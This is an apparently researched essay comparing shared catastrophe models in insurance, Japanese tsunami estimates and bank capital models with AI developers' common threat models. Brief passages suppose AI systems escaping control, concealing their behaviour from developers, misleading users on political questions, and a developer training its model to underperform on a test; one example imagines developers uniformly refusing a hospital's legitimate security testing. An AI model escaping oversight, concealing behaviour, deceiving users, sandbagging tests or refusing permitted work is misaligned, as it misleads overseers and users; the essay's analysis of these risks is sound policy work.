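The total number of bankruptcy events was similar in all four settings, but the events differed in size. The table shows the number of events in which more than 10 percent of insurers and reinsurers failed.

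| Risk models in use | Standard capital, with reinsurance | Standard capital, no reinsurance | Half the capital, with reinsurance | Half the capital, no reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

In the standard version, going from one model to four reduced these large failures by 63 percent, from about 11 per run to 4. With one model, the worst events bankrupted more than a third of the industry.

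The amount of capital mattered more than the number of models. Firms that all used one model but held standard capital had 4,212 large failures, while firms with four models and half the capital had 10,323. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to capital is probably a safeguard that works even against pathways nobody foresaw, such as the ability to shut down a model quickly. If the comparison holds, such safeguards could do more good than varied threat models.

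Shared overestimates also did harm. With one model, about 50 percent more properties went without insurance than with four. A press release from INET Oxford, the researchers' institute, gives a larger effect for the published version, in which four models halve the number of uninsured properties. AI developers could have a similar problem if a common threat model exaggerated a danger. A hospital's security staff might want an AI model's help to test their own network. If one developer refuses, they can try another, unless every developer refuses for the same reason.

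The simulation shows that shared errors make failures happen together. It gives less evidence that simultaneous failures do more harm, because Heinrich and colleagues did not estimate whether ten bankruptcies in one month hurt policyholders more than ten spread over a decade. Unpaid claims followed a pattern similar to that of bankruptcies, but weaker. The simulation does include one way for failures to compound, since a bankrupt reinsurer can't pay the insurers that rely on it. In the settings with two or more models and standard capital, large failures were 17 to 27 percent more common with reinsurance than without it.

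The design also favors diversity. No two simulated models underestimate the same region, though real models often share mistakes. This is like assuming that AI developers' methods have no hard pathways in common. The simulated models are also equally accurate, so a regulator can't use the results to decide whether to encourage a second model that is worse than the first. Heinrich and colleagues say their results describe an "entirely hypothetical world", because they did not fit the simulation to data from real insurance markets. The direction of the effect is believable, but the 63 percent figure doesn't apply to real insurers, and still less to AI developers.

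### Real insurers and their models

Bermuda is a center for catastrophe insurance, and its regulator asks the larger commercial insurers each year which vendors' models they use. The main vendors are RMS and AIR, and almost none of the insurers still report using a third, EQECAT. The table combines figures from the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda* (2016), its *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) and, for 2017, Heinrich and colleagues.

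| Share of insurers that used | 2011 | 2015 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one vendor's model | 39% | 49% | 59% | 87% |
| Models from two vendors | 39% | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Models from all three | 21% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RMS, alone or with others | 94% | 91% | 81% | 50% |
| AIR, alone or with others | 64% | 61% | 59% | 63% |

Heinrich and colleagues read the figures up to 2017 as evidence of low and declining diversity. That is true within firms, since fewer insurers can check one vendor's model against another's. But the industry has become less dependent on a single vendor. In 2011, an error in the RMS model would have reached 94 percent of these insurers, although most of them also had a second model. In 2024, an error in AIR, the more popular model, would have reached 63 percent, but most of those insurers had no model from another vendor. It isn't clear whether the industry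 was safer in 2011 or 2024.

The survey is small, so the figures can change quickly. The 2024 percentages fit a group of about 30 insurers, and a year earlier 30 percent of respondents had used both AIR and RMS. Insurers also don't rely entirely on vendors. In 2024, 41 percent had built their own models, and on average insurers added about 12 percent to their modeled losses, partly as a precaution against error. Even so, the Bermuda Monetary Authority warns that if vendor models underestimate losses, the error could hurt capital across the industry.

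The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's 2015 white paper, *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, gives several reasons for insurers to converge. The insurer Amlin and the Oxford Martin School organized the group, which included academics, insurers, a Bank of England official, and employees of RMS and AIR. According to the paper, catastrophe models are so expensive to build that only a few vendors can survive. Regulators may also look harder for errors in models that don't fit their expectations. Managers gain little by choosing assumptions that differ from those of competitors, since consultants' surveys show what everyone else assumes. The last two pressures could easily affect AI developers too.

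The white paper argues that the more an industry relies on one source of knowledge, the less it gains when the source is right and the more it loses when the source is wrong. That is plausible for harms that compound, but it doesn't hold when a single unprepared firm is enough to cause the harm. In that case, a good common source is worth more when every firm uses it.

The working party recommends that regulators tolerate justified differences between firms' estimates. It also suggests an industry-wide exercise in which firms work out what would happen if a major model had a serious flaw. But it says a variety of models is "not a panacea", because models that differ in many ways can still make the same wrong prediction about a rare event. Models fitted to the same historical data tend to share errors, and the paper cites Knight and Leveson's experiment with programmers as a warning.

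The white paper and the simulation are not fully independent. MS Amlin (formerly Amlin) paid for the simulation, and Heinrich and colleagues thank two Amlin members of the working party for discussions.

### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

Japan's nuclear industry had a common method for estimating the largest tsunami a plant might face. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published it in 2002, and part of a 2008 industry design guideline was based on it. JSCE (2016) confirms that the assumed tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi came from this method. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami higher than assumed flooded the plant, cut off its power and led to a severe nuclear accident. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the Onagawa plant survived a tsunami of about the same height. Onagawa stood on higher ground, partly on the advice of its operator's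 own experts.

*Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), by two of the operator's engineers, only partly supports the conclusion that the common method failed and separate judgment succeeded. When the company applied to build the first reactor in 1970, historical records and interviews suggested a tsunami of about 3 meters. The company already favored a site level of around 15 meters. A committee of nine experts, set up by the company in 1968, warned that an earthquake farther south, like those of 869 and 1611, might cause a higher tsunami. The committee agreed that 15 meters would be enough, and the company built at 14.8.

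Separate judgment did protect Onagawa, but the common method also worked there. In 2002 the operator used it to estimate a maximum tsunami of 13.6 meters, and in 2011 the water reached about 13 meters. The operator had also set the site's elevation decades before the common method existed, so it never had to choose between the method and its own judgment.

The disaster at Fukushima had other causes too. The American Nuclear Society mentions questions about why the operator was allowed to excavate the site to make the port easier to reach. The earthquake magnitudes in official forecasts for the region were also far too low. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the 2005 national hazard map gave a maximum magnitude of 7.7 to 8.0 off Fukushima and Onagawa. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of about 9. A later version of the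 map divided northeastern Japan into five zones and did not consider an earthquake that ruptured several at once.

Not everyone shared the official source's blind spot. Papers in 2007 and 2008 had suggested that magnitude 9 earthquakes could happen wherever one of the Earth's plates slides beneath another, as happens off this coast. Japan's disaster planners do not seem to have taken them into account. So one warning can protect everyone only if the people who need it pay attention.

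Onagawa's margin was also thin. The earthquake lowered the coast there by about a meter, and the tsunami disabled two of the plant's emergency generators by flooding their cooling pumps.

The case is therefore poor evidence against common methods. It better illustrates a weakest-link harm, because the caution of Onagawa's operator protected Onagawa but not the people who lived near Fukushima.

### Which structure fits which harm from AI

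No study seems to have measured how damage from AI grows with the number of unprepared developers, so matching harms to structures is a matter of judgment.

Misuse mostly looks like a weakest-link harm, because an attacker can choose among models. A common threat model helps most with this kind of harm, but only if attackers try several models. If an attacker tries only one company's model, there is an 18 percent chance that the company has missed their pathway, whether the five developers work separately or share one analysis of average quality.

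Whether shared errors do more damage than separate ones also depends on how many developers take part. Suppose a sixth developer, as thorough as the others, works alone without seeing the pooled list. The chance that at least one of the six has missed a pathway is 19 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for the original five. If the sixth developer publishes an equally capable model with no effective safeguards, attackers can use that one, and the other five gain little by closing their own gaps.

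A single biological attack could be catastrophic, so the first unprepared developer matters most. Cyberattacks on hospitals, by contrast, are usually smaller, and their damage may simply add up until there are so many attacks that neighboring hospitals can't take one another's patients. A warning can be very effective if the supplier of a vulnerable program can fix it for every hospital.

Loss of control is the hardest threat to classify, because people disagree about what would happen after the first failure. If one escaped AI system could do irreversible damage by itself, a single unprepared developer would be enough to cause it, so a common threat model that left fewer gaps would help even if developers all shared the remaining ones. If people could contain one such system with the help of other companies' models, the greater danger would be that several systems fail at once, or that the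 models used for containment have the same flaw as the escaped system.

If the first failures are mild, they can serve as warnings. The break-ins during tests in 2026 did to some extent, since Anthropic built new tests from other companies' incidents as well as its own. But developers can learn only from failures they detect, so they would get no warning from a system that concealed its behavior.

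Shared errors are most likely to compound when they cause society-wide harms. Suppose several popular models share an undetected tendency to mislead users about the same political question. A user who checks one model's answer against another's would see them agree and might become more confident in a false claim. If only one model had the tendency, the comparison could expose it. Similarly, if every supplier's model failed in the same way, organizations that depend on AI couldn't switch to one that worked.

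These are the AI harms that most resemble the insurance simulation, and a common threat model that omits something important could do the most damage here. But some society-wide harms may not compound. If models deceive people one at a time and the victims don't influence one another, the total damage is only the sum of the individual harms. Many of these harms would also develop slowly, which gives developers and outside researchers more time to notice them and warn others.

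## Standardized and internal risk models in banking

Insurers can mostly choose their own catastrophe models. Banks have less freedom, because a bank's risk model helps determine how much of its funding must come from shareholders. For almost twenty years, regulators have let some banks calculate risk with their own models while others use weights from a common rulebook. This has let researchers compare the two methods on the same borrowers. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for AI developers' threat models.

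### From a loan to a capital requirement

A bank lends out mostly borrowed money, much of it from depositors. When borrowers don't repay, the losses fall first on the bank's capital, which is roughly the money its shareholders have paid in plus the profits it has kept. A bank with little capital can fail after modest losses, so regulators set a minimum amount of capital.

A bank's minimum capital depends on how risky its loans are. The bank multiplies each loan by a percentage called a risk weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must hold capital equal to a set share of that total. If the share is 8 percent, a €1 million loan to a company with a risk weight of 100 percent requires €80,000 of capital. A €1 million mortgage with a risk weight of 20 percent counts as €200,000 of risk-weighted assets and requires €16,000.

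The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for banks, introduced risk weights in 1988. Its first agreement sorted assets into a few broad groups with fixed weights. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), the main objection was that riskier loans in a group paid more interest but required no more capital. A bank could therefore raise its profits by choosing the riskiest loans in each group.

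The committee's second agreement, Basel II, offered banks two methods. In the standardized approach, the rulebook fixes the weights according to features such as the type of borrower, its credit rating from an outside agency, or the size of the mortgage relative to the value of the house. A bank that uses an internal model instead estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year and, in the more advanced version, how much the borrower would owe at that point and what share of it the bank would lose. It enters these estimates into a formula that the regulator has set. If the formula gives the company loan a weight of 60 percent instead of 100, the capital requirement falls from €80,000 to €48,000.

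Internal models are only partly independent, because all the banks that use them share the definition of default and the formula. The banks differ in their numerical estimates and in how they arrive at them.

### Different weights for the same borrowers

A bank with low average risk weights may have safe loans or optimistic models. To separate the two explanations, the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolios of loans to governments, banks and companies. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were.

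The committee expressed the disagreement as its effect on a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, meaning capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that 22 of the 32 banks would have stayed within one percentage point of that ratio. The outliers would have moved by as much as two points in either direction. At those extremes, a bank with €10 billion of capital would report a ratio of 12 percent if its models put its risk-weighted assets at €83 billion, and 8 percent if they put them at €125 billion.

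The exercise measured how much the banks disagreed, so it can't show which of them were right. It also covered a minor part of the variation in real risk weights. In data from more than 100 banks, the committee found that most of that variation came from differences in what the banks owned.

A later study by the committee found average weights on mortgage portfolios that ranged from 5 to 80 percent, according to Arnal and Lannoo. With an 8 percent requirement, a €1 million mortgage would need €4,000 of capital at the lowest weight and €64,000 at the highest. This is weaker evidence against the models than the 2013 result, though the range looks far more alarming, because the banks were assessing their own mortgages and some may have had much safer customers.

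The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, inspected their internal models. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations, which began in 2016, at 65 banks. Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies and rated about 30 percent of them as severe. The ECB expected its corrections to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12 percent, or €275 billion. It still concluded that banks could continue using internal models.

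The 12 percent figure suggests that the models' errors tended to favor the banks, but it isn't a neutral estimate of their bias. The ECB took immediate action when inspectors found that a fault led to too little capital, for example by limiting the use of the model, but it had less reason to hurry when a model was too cautious. The ECB says that some deficiencies arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently in the past.

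### Understated risk in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested whether banks understate risk when they gain from doing so. They used Germany's official register of large loans, which records nearly every loan of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their sample applied to use internal models. These were mostly large banks, and they made about half of the loans.

The German supervisor approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, over several years. During that time, a bank had some loans under its own models and others still under fixed weights. It estimated a probability of default for both, but the estimate affected its capital requirement only for the loans under its models.

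Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks, and each estimates the chance that it will default within a year. At the first bank, the loan belongs to a portfolio that has already moved to the internal model, so a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold. The second bank's portfolio is still waiting for approval, so a lower estimate would not yet have that effect. If the first bank's estimate is consistently lower, the manufacturer's own circumstances can't be the reason, because both banks are estimating the same thing.

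Behn and colleagues found that banks' default estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected capital requirements. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by about 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Losses on these loans were similar or higher, so the loans were not safer. Banks also charged similar or higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew this. The estimates were furthest below actual default rates where banks had the most to gain, such as at banks short of capital.

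If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under internal models, an increase of 76 percent. This increase is much larger than 12.5 to 17.5 percent because it comes from comparing the estimates with later defaults, not with other banks' estimates. The data end in 2012 and include a recession. The recession probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gap appeared in every year and the same banks' estimates for loans still under fixed weights had no similar bias.

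The banks may have underestimated risk without falsifying anything. Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved from fixed weights to the internal model. The worst underestimates were for new loans. In 2010, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. One reason may be that loan officers had less incentive to record bad impressions of a company that weren't reflected in its accounts.

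The rule also helped banks that were already large. Those that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that didn't. The study is persuasive because it compares estimates for the same borrower, but it covers only one country and the first few years of a new system. Later ECB inspections may have corrected some of the problem.

*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of the wider research, favors simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets without weighting them for risk. Such a rule leaves a bank little room to understate risk, but it requires as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, which is the problem that regulators introduced internal models to solve.

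### The case for internal models

The best argument for internal models is that they can reflect differences in risk that the standardized approach misses. Two companies without credit ratings may get the same standardized risk weight, though one has steady profits and little debt and the other is close to bankruptcy. A bank that has lent to both for years may know a great deal about them. If its capital requirement doesn't reflect that knowledge, the bank has some reason to prefer lending to the weaker company, which pays more interest.

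Arnal and Lannoo point out that fixed weights, too, can make comparisons misleading. Two banks with the same standardized total may have very different risks if one specializes in a kind of lending whose risk the fixed weights measure poorly. Internal models could in principle make such banks more comparable if the banks modeled risk consistently, but the 2013 exercise and the German study suggest that they often didn't.

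Banks also have to maintain staff, data and systems to get a model approved. German banks had to show that they had used a model internally for at least three years before they could use it to set capital requirements. A bank that uses the standardized approach can still build such models for its own lending decisions, and many have good reason to. But if the models no longer lower capital requirements, managers may cut the staff who maintain them.

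### Whether common weights cause herding

Defenders of internal models also argue that common weights push banks into the same assets. If the earlier €1 million company loan and €1 million mortgage each earn €8,000 a year after costs, the company loan returns 10 percent on its required capital of €80,000, while the mortgage returns 50 percent on its €16,000. The higher return does no harm if mortgages are that much safer, but if the rulebook's weight is too low, every bank that uses it has the same reason to buy too many mortgages, and they will all lose money together when house prices fall.

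In *Embrace internal model diversity*, Bak and van Drooge (2024) make a broader version of this argument, saying that when all banks measure risk in the same way, they "will also all ignore the same risks". Opponents of common threat models have nearly the same worry. Bak and van Drooge work for PGGM, a Dutch pension investor that is paid to take on part of the risk of banks' loans, and they say openly that these deals depend on good internal models. In a Risk.net article, risk modelers also said that the rush to standardized approaches increases herding. Modelers' jobs depend partly on the survival of internal models, and banks save capital by using them. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

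Direct evidence is scarce. Behn and colleagues mention the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low risk weights on mortgage-backed securities attracted banks to them before the financial crisis. So many banks bought them that the securities' fall in value threatened the whole system. This is a plausible example of herding caused by a regulatory weight, but one episode can't show how much of the buying the weight caused, since investors not subject to bank capital requirements bought such securities too.

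The evidence on internal models gives some reason to doubt that they prevent herding. In the 2013 exercise, banks mostly ranked borrowers in the same order. If every bank's model rates the same companies as the safest, every bank has a reason to lend to them, even if the banks disagree about the exact probabilities of default. In Germany, banks with internal models expanded their lending most to companies with low estimated probabilities of default, as the regulation intended, but they also understated the risk of those companies most. Banks that estimate different levels of risk might still choose different kinds of asset. The banks in the 2013 exercise disagreed most about the risk of governments, so their models may have given them different reasons to hold government debt.

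A good test would measure how much banks' portfolios overlap and whether the overlap grows when banks move from internal models to fixed weights. The German data would allow the reverse test, of whether overlap shrinks when banks move from fixed weights to internal models, but Behn and colleagues studied a different question. The insurance simulation in the last section can't settle whether common weights cause herding, because its designers assumed that each model erred in a different place. Herding is a reasonable concern, but the evidence that banks understate risk is much stronger than the evidence that common weights make them fail together.

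### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a compromise called the output floor. A bank may still use internal models, but its total risk-weighted assets may not be less than 72.5 percent of what the standardized approach would give. Arnal and Lannoo reproduce the committee's own example, in which the amounts could be in billions of euros:

| Type of risk | Bank's own calculation | Standardized calculation |
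|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (borrowers don't repay) | 62 | 124 |
| Market risk (investments lose value) | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (fraud, errors, lawsuits) | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5. The bank's own figure of 76 is lower, so it must use 101.5. With an 8 percent requirement, it needs 8.12 of capital, compared with 6.08 under its own calculation and 11.2 under the standardized one. If it has 10 of capital, the floor lowers its reported ratio from 13.2 to 9.9 percent without any change in its loans or capital.

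The floor makes banks more comparable only when their modeled totals fall below it. A second bank with the same standardized total of 140 and a modeled total of 90 would also have to use 101.5, so the difference between the two banks' models would not affect their ratios. If the second bank's models gave 110, the floor would have no effect on it, and the banks' ratios would still differ partly because of their models.

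The bank in the example also has less reason to work on its models. It could raise its estimate of credit risk from 62 to 87.5 without needing more capital, because its total would only just reach the floor of 101.5. It therefore gains nothing from understating risk further, and it gains from a better estimate only if that helps it choose loans. It could also abandon its market risk model without needing more capital, because its own total would rise from 76 to 78, still well below the floor. A single credit risk model can use up all the savings that the floor permits, and according to *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, another Risk.net article, banks were struggling to justify market risk models for this reason.

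Errors in the standardized weights carry over to the floor. If the weights understate an asset's risk by half, the floor for that asset is half as high as it should be for every bank. A bank whose own model captures the risk must still use its own total if that is higher than the floor, but the floor does not correct a bank whose model makes the same error.

### The dispute in 2026

On March 19, 2026, the three US bank regulators proposed removing most internal models from the capital rules for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a single "expanded risk-based approach", with regulator-set methods for credit and operational risk. Risk weights would vary with more features than before, such as a borrower's repayment history. Banks could still use approved models for market risk. The proposal would end the current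 system, in which, according to the FDIC (the US deposit insurer and one of the three regulators), the largest banks calculate two sets of capital ratios and have to satisfy the stricter one.

One Federal Reserve governor voted against the proposals (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

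The US proposal has no general output floor, and European banks could cite that to argue for weakening Europe's. Arnal and Lannoo argue that the comparison is misleading, because a floor under internal models has little purpose once most of the models are gone. They are more worried about market risk, where in some cases a bank could, with approval, use the standardized figure if it was lower than its own model's. The standardized figure would then act as a ceiling on the model's result.

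A common method also need not be strict. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes proposals that would give banks less freedom in measuring risk while slightly lowering capital requirements. The regulators expect total capital in the banking system to fall modestly.

The European Union kept internal models and is phasing in the floor. The next table applies the EU's schedule to the bank in the Basel example and omits some temporary exceptions.

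| Year | Floor as a share of the standardized total | Floor | Total the bank must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 70 | 76 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 77 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 84 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 91 |
| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 98 |
| 2030 onward | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 |

The floor barely affects this bank in 2026, and most of the effect is still to come. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reports that the full rules would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average rise of 8 percent. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, banks would need about €40 billion more capital, so they have a good deal to gain from a change to the rules.

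The European Commission asked in a 2026 consultation whether it should revise the output floor. Arnal and Lannoo report that the European Banking Federation, which represents banks, wants to extend the temporary exceptions and apply the floor only to whole banking groups, not to each subsidiary. It also supports a lower percentage, but less strongly. The ECB's supervisors have warned governments against reducing capital requirements for the sake of competitiveness. The French supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor, which the Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026).

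The Commission adopted a report on the competitiveness of EU banks in July. In International Banker's *Europe’s Banking Future* (2026), Commissioner Maria Luís Albuquerque says the Commission wants to integrate the banking market, make banks more competitive and simplify the rules. The EU plans to reform banking by early 2027, according to Euronews' *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (2026). According to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026), making the output floor's temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements more by 2033 than the other options for the floor.

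One of those temporary exceptions partly defeats the purpose of the floor, because it makes the standardized total, which is supposed to check banks' own estimates, depend on one of them. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may give a company without a credit rating a weight of 65 percent, instead of the usual 100 percent, if the bank estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5 percent or less. For €1 billion of such loans, this lowers the full floor from €725 million to about €471 million. In the German study, banks understated risk most for companies with low estimated probabilities of default, which are the companies that qualify.

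### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI developers resemble banks most closely in their incentives. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, and a developer that does the same may need fewer safeguards or be able to release a model sooner. The German evidence suggests that these incentives could bias developers' estimates even if nobody lies. For example, an analyst who has to guess how many criminal groups will misuse a model might choose the lower of two defensible figures more often when a release depends on the estimate.

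But no study of AI developers shows such a bias. Researchers could look for it by adapting the German method and having each company assess both its own model and a competitor's. If companies regularly rated their own models as less dangerous than competitors rated them, that would be some evidence of bias. However, companies might exaggerate the danger of a competitor's model, whereas the German banks gained nothing by exaggerating the risk of loans under fixed weights.

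Banks are also supervised much more closely than AI developers. A German bank could not use a model for its capital requirement until the supervisor had examined and approved it. The ECB later sent inspectors to 65 banks. Even so, supervision was hard, since many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. In Europe and California, no authority has to approve an AI developer's risk model before the developer relies on it. If banks understated risk under close supervision, AI developers with the same incentive could probably do so more easily.

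Another important difference is that banks can check their risk estimates against loss data. A bank with 10,000 similar loans that estimates a default rate of 0.27 percent when the true rate is 0.38 percent would expect 27 defaults in a year and get about 38. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely produce such a large excess, and a few years of data would expose the error. But defaults cluster in recessions, so finding the error would take longer.

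An AI developer that estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent when it is really 2 percent can't learn much about its error from experience. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years is 90 percent if the yearly chance is 1 percent and 82 percent if it is 2 percent. Small cyberattacks are frequent enough to provide better data if investigators can tell which attackers used AI and how much it helped.

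Some bank lending has a similar shortage of data. Governments, other banks and large companies rarely default, and the Basel Committee suggested that scarce data might partly explain why banks disagreed about their risk. The ECB found severe problems in 96 percent of its investigations of models for such borrowers and blamed some of the faults on the small number of observations. It also found severe problems in 95 percent of the investigations that examined loss estimates for consumers and small businesses, so the 96 percent figure doesn't prove that scarce data make models worse. Regulators still responded by trusting the models less, and the final Basel III rules no longer allow banks to use the advanced method for large companies or other banks. If AI regulators followed this example, they would give developers less freedom to set their own probabilities for rare catastrophes than for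 common crimes.

However, a regulator that set those probabilities would have no more data than the developers. Bank regulators could base standardized weights on long experience of loan losses, but an official figure for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would rest on expert judgment, as the developers' figures do. Using the official figure would make developers' results more comparable but not more accurate.

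Banks also measure every risk in money, so a regulator can add up credit, market and operational risk and compare the total with a floor. AI developers have no common unit. One may report a novice's success rate in a laboratory, while another may report a label such as "moderate". A floor for AI risk estimates would be meaningless until developers expressed their results in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage.

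Capital also absorbs a bank's losses whatever their cause, while most AI safeguards work only against particular pathways to harm. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a model from breaking into a hospital's software supplier. If a threat model omits a pathway, the developer may therefore have no protection against it.

The banking evidence is a fairly good argument for limiting AI developers' freedom to choose favorable numbers, but it has little bearing on correlated blind spots, or on whether developers should all work from the same list of pathways to harm. Two banks that lend to the same manufacturer both estimate the chance that it defaults, and neither has to list the causes, because a default counts whether it comes from a recession, a fraud or a fire at the factory. AI developers do have to list the pathways, because they design tests and safeguards for each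 one separately.

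## Whether compliance displaces original analysis

AI developers have few people with the skills to search for harm pathways. Critics of common threat models fear that a required list of pathways would take up these people's time and leave nobody to look for pathways the list omits. Such crowding out, in which work done to satisfy a requirement replaces a developer's own analysis, would make correlated blind spots harder to fix because developers would have no analyses of their own to pool.

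### The premises of the argument

The argument that compliance crowds out original analysis has four premises. A company's analysts have limited time. Overseers check only whether the company completed the required threat model. A finding outside that model creates a burden for the company and earns it no credit. Analysts who stop searching for new pathways lose the skill, so the company can't easily resume the search.

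The first premise is true but doesn't prove much by itself. Suppose a developer's threat modeling team has 100 working days before a release and spends 70 of them on familiar pathways and 30 looking for unfamiliar ones. Ready-made tests from a common model then cut the familiar work to 40 days. If the compliance paperwork takes 20 days, the team has 40 days left for unfamiliar pathways, 10 more than before. If the paperwork takes 50 days, the team has only 10 left. The requirement reduces the time for original work only if the paperwork takes more than the 30 days that the shared tests save.

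The second premise matters more because it affects whether the team keeps the time it saves. In the 20-day case, a manager may notice that the team can satisfy the regulator in 60 days and reassign people for the remaining 40. The search for unfamiliar pathways then falls from 30 days to none, even though the common model made the team more efficient. A manager who worries about lawsuits or disasters as well as the regulator would have a reason to let the team keep the 40 days.

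California's SB 53 lends some support to the third premise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company could be fined for failing to search for unfamiliar pathways only if it had promised to search. A company that finds a new pathway may also have to test for it, add a safeguard and explain it publicly, while a competitor that didn't look avoids that work. But a company that finds a serious danger before release may avoid losses much larger than any fine.

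The fourth premise is plausible, but there is little evidence for it among threat modelers. The nearest parallel is in banking, where managers have less reason to keep the staff who maintain internal models once an output floor makes those models' results irrelevant to capital requirements. AI also changes so quickly that a team would have a lot to catch up on after a year without searching for new threats.

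### Gaming and stale models

Critics often raise crowding out together with gaming and staleness, but the three problems have different remedies. The examples use the earlier hospital threat model, which covers attackers who enter by email but not those who enter through a software supplier.

| Problem | In the hospital example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | A developer trains its AI model to do badly on the test network, although criminals find it as useful as before | Keep the details of the test secret, or vary them |
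| Staleness | Criminals switch from email to suppliers, and nobody updates the common threat model | Update it more often |
| Crowding out | An analyst who would have thought of suppliers spends the month documenting the email test | Protect time for original analysis, or give credit for it |

Compliance can crowd out original analysis even if every developer is honest and the common threat model is accurate and up to date. The remedies can also conflict. If a regulator publishes its test, outsiders can point out where it is out of date, but developers can game it more easily. If the regulator updates the common model every few months, analysts spend more time on compliance.

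### The Federal Reserve's stress-test models

The best-known dispute about whether compliance crowds out original analysis concerns US banks. Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. It applies its own models to data from the banks, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

For years the Fed kept the details of these models secret, and bankers complained of a "black box". Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, defended the secrecy in 2013. According to American Banker's *Bernanke defends confidentiality of stress test calculations*, he wanted to avoid a "model monoculture" that would be "susceptible to a single, common failure". If banks could see the Fed's models, they might copy them and stop building models suited to their own risks.

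The Fed also made banks run their own stress tests. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a Risk.net article, quotes a 2011 comparison by William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed. He said a supervisor that told banks exactly how to perform the test would be like a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem and never learns whether the child can do the work alone. At first, every bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run its own test. Since reforms enacted in 2019, only the eight most important banks have had to do so every year. Some other large banks must do so every two years, and most banks no longer have to.

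In October 2025 the Fed's board proposed to publish its models in full and to invite public comment on the models and scenarios each year. Bank trade associations had sued the Fed for this kind of openness the previous December. Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. The sixth of his ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) is the crowding-out argument. He expects banks to invest less in their own risk management and to concentrate on the Fed's models and the limited range of conditions in its scenarios, which may erode their ability to identify risks independently. He calls the result "model monoculture", a term he takes from Bernanke.

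He also objects that a lengthy public review each year could keep the Fed from updating its models as banks invent new products, and he expects banks to buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, gives an earlier example of gaming. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they offered no real protection, because renewing them would have become far too expensive as an actual recession approached. The banks needed some skill to do this, since the Fed had not yet published its models in full. A bank can therefore game a test without having lost its ability to analyze risk, though its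 analysts might have used their time better.

Most public arguments for disclosure are about fairness and accuracy. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as saying the tests had suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful appeals process. The bank groups that had sued said anyone would now be able to review the models and suggest how they could reflect risk better.

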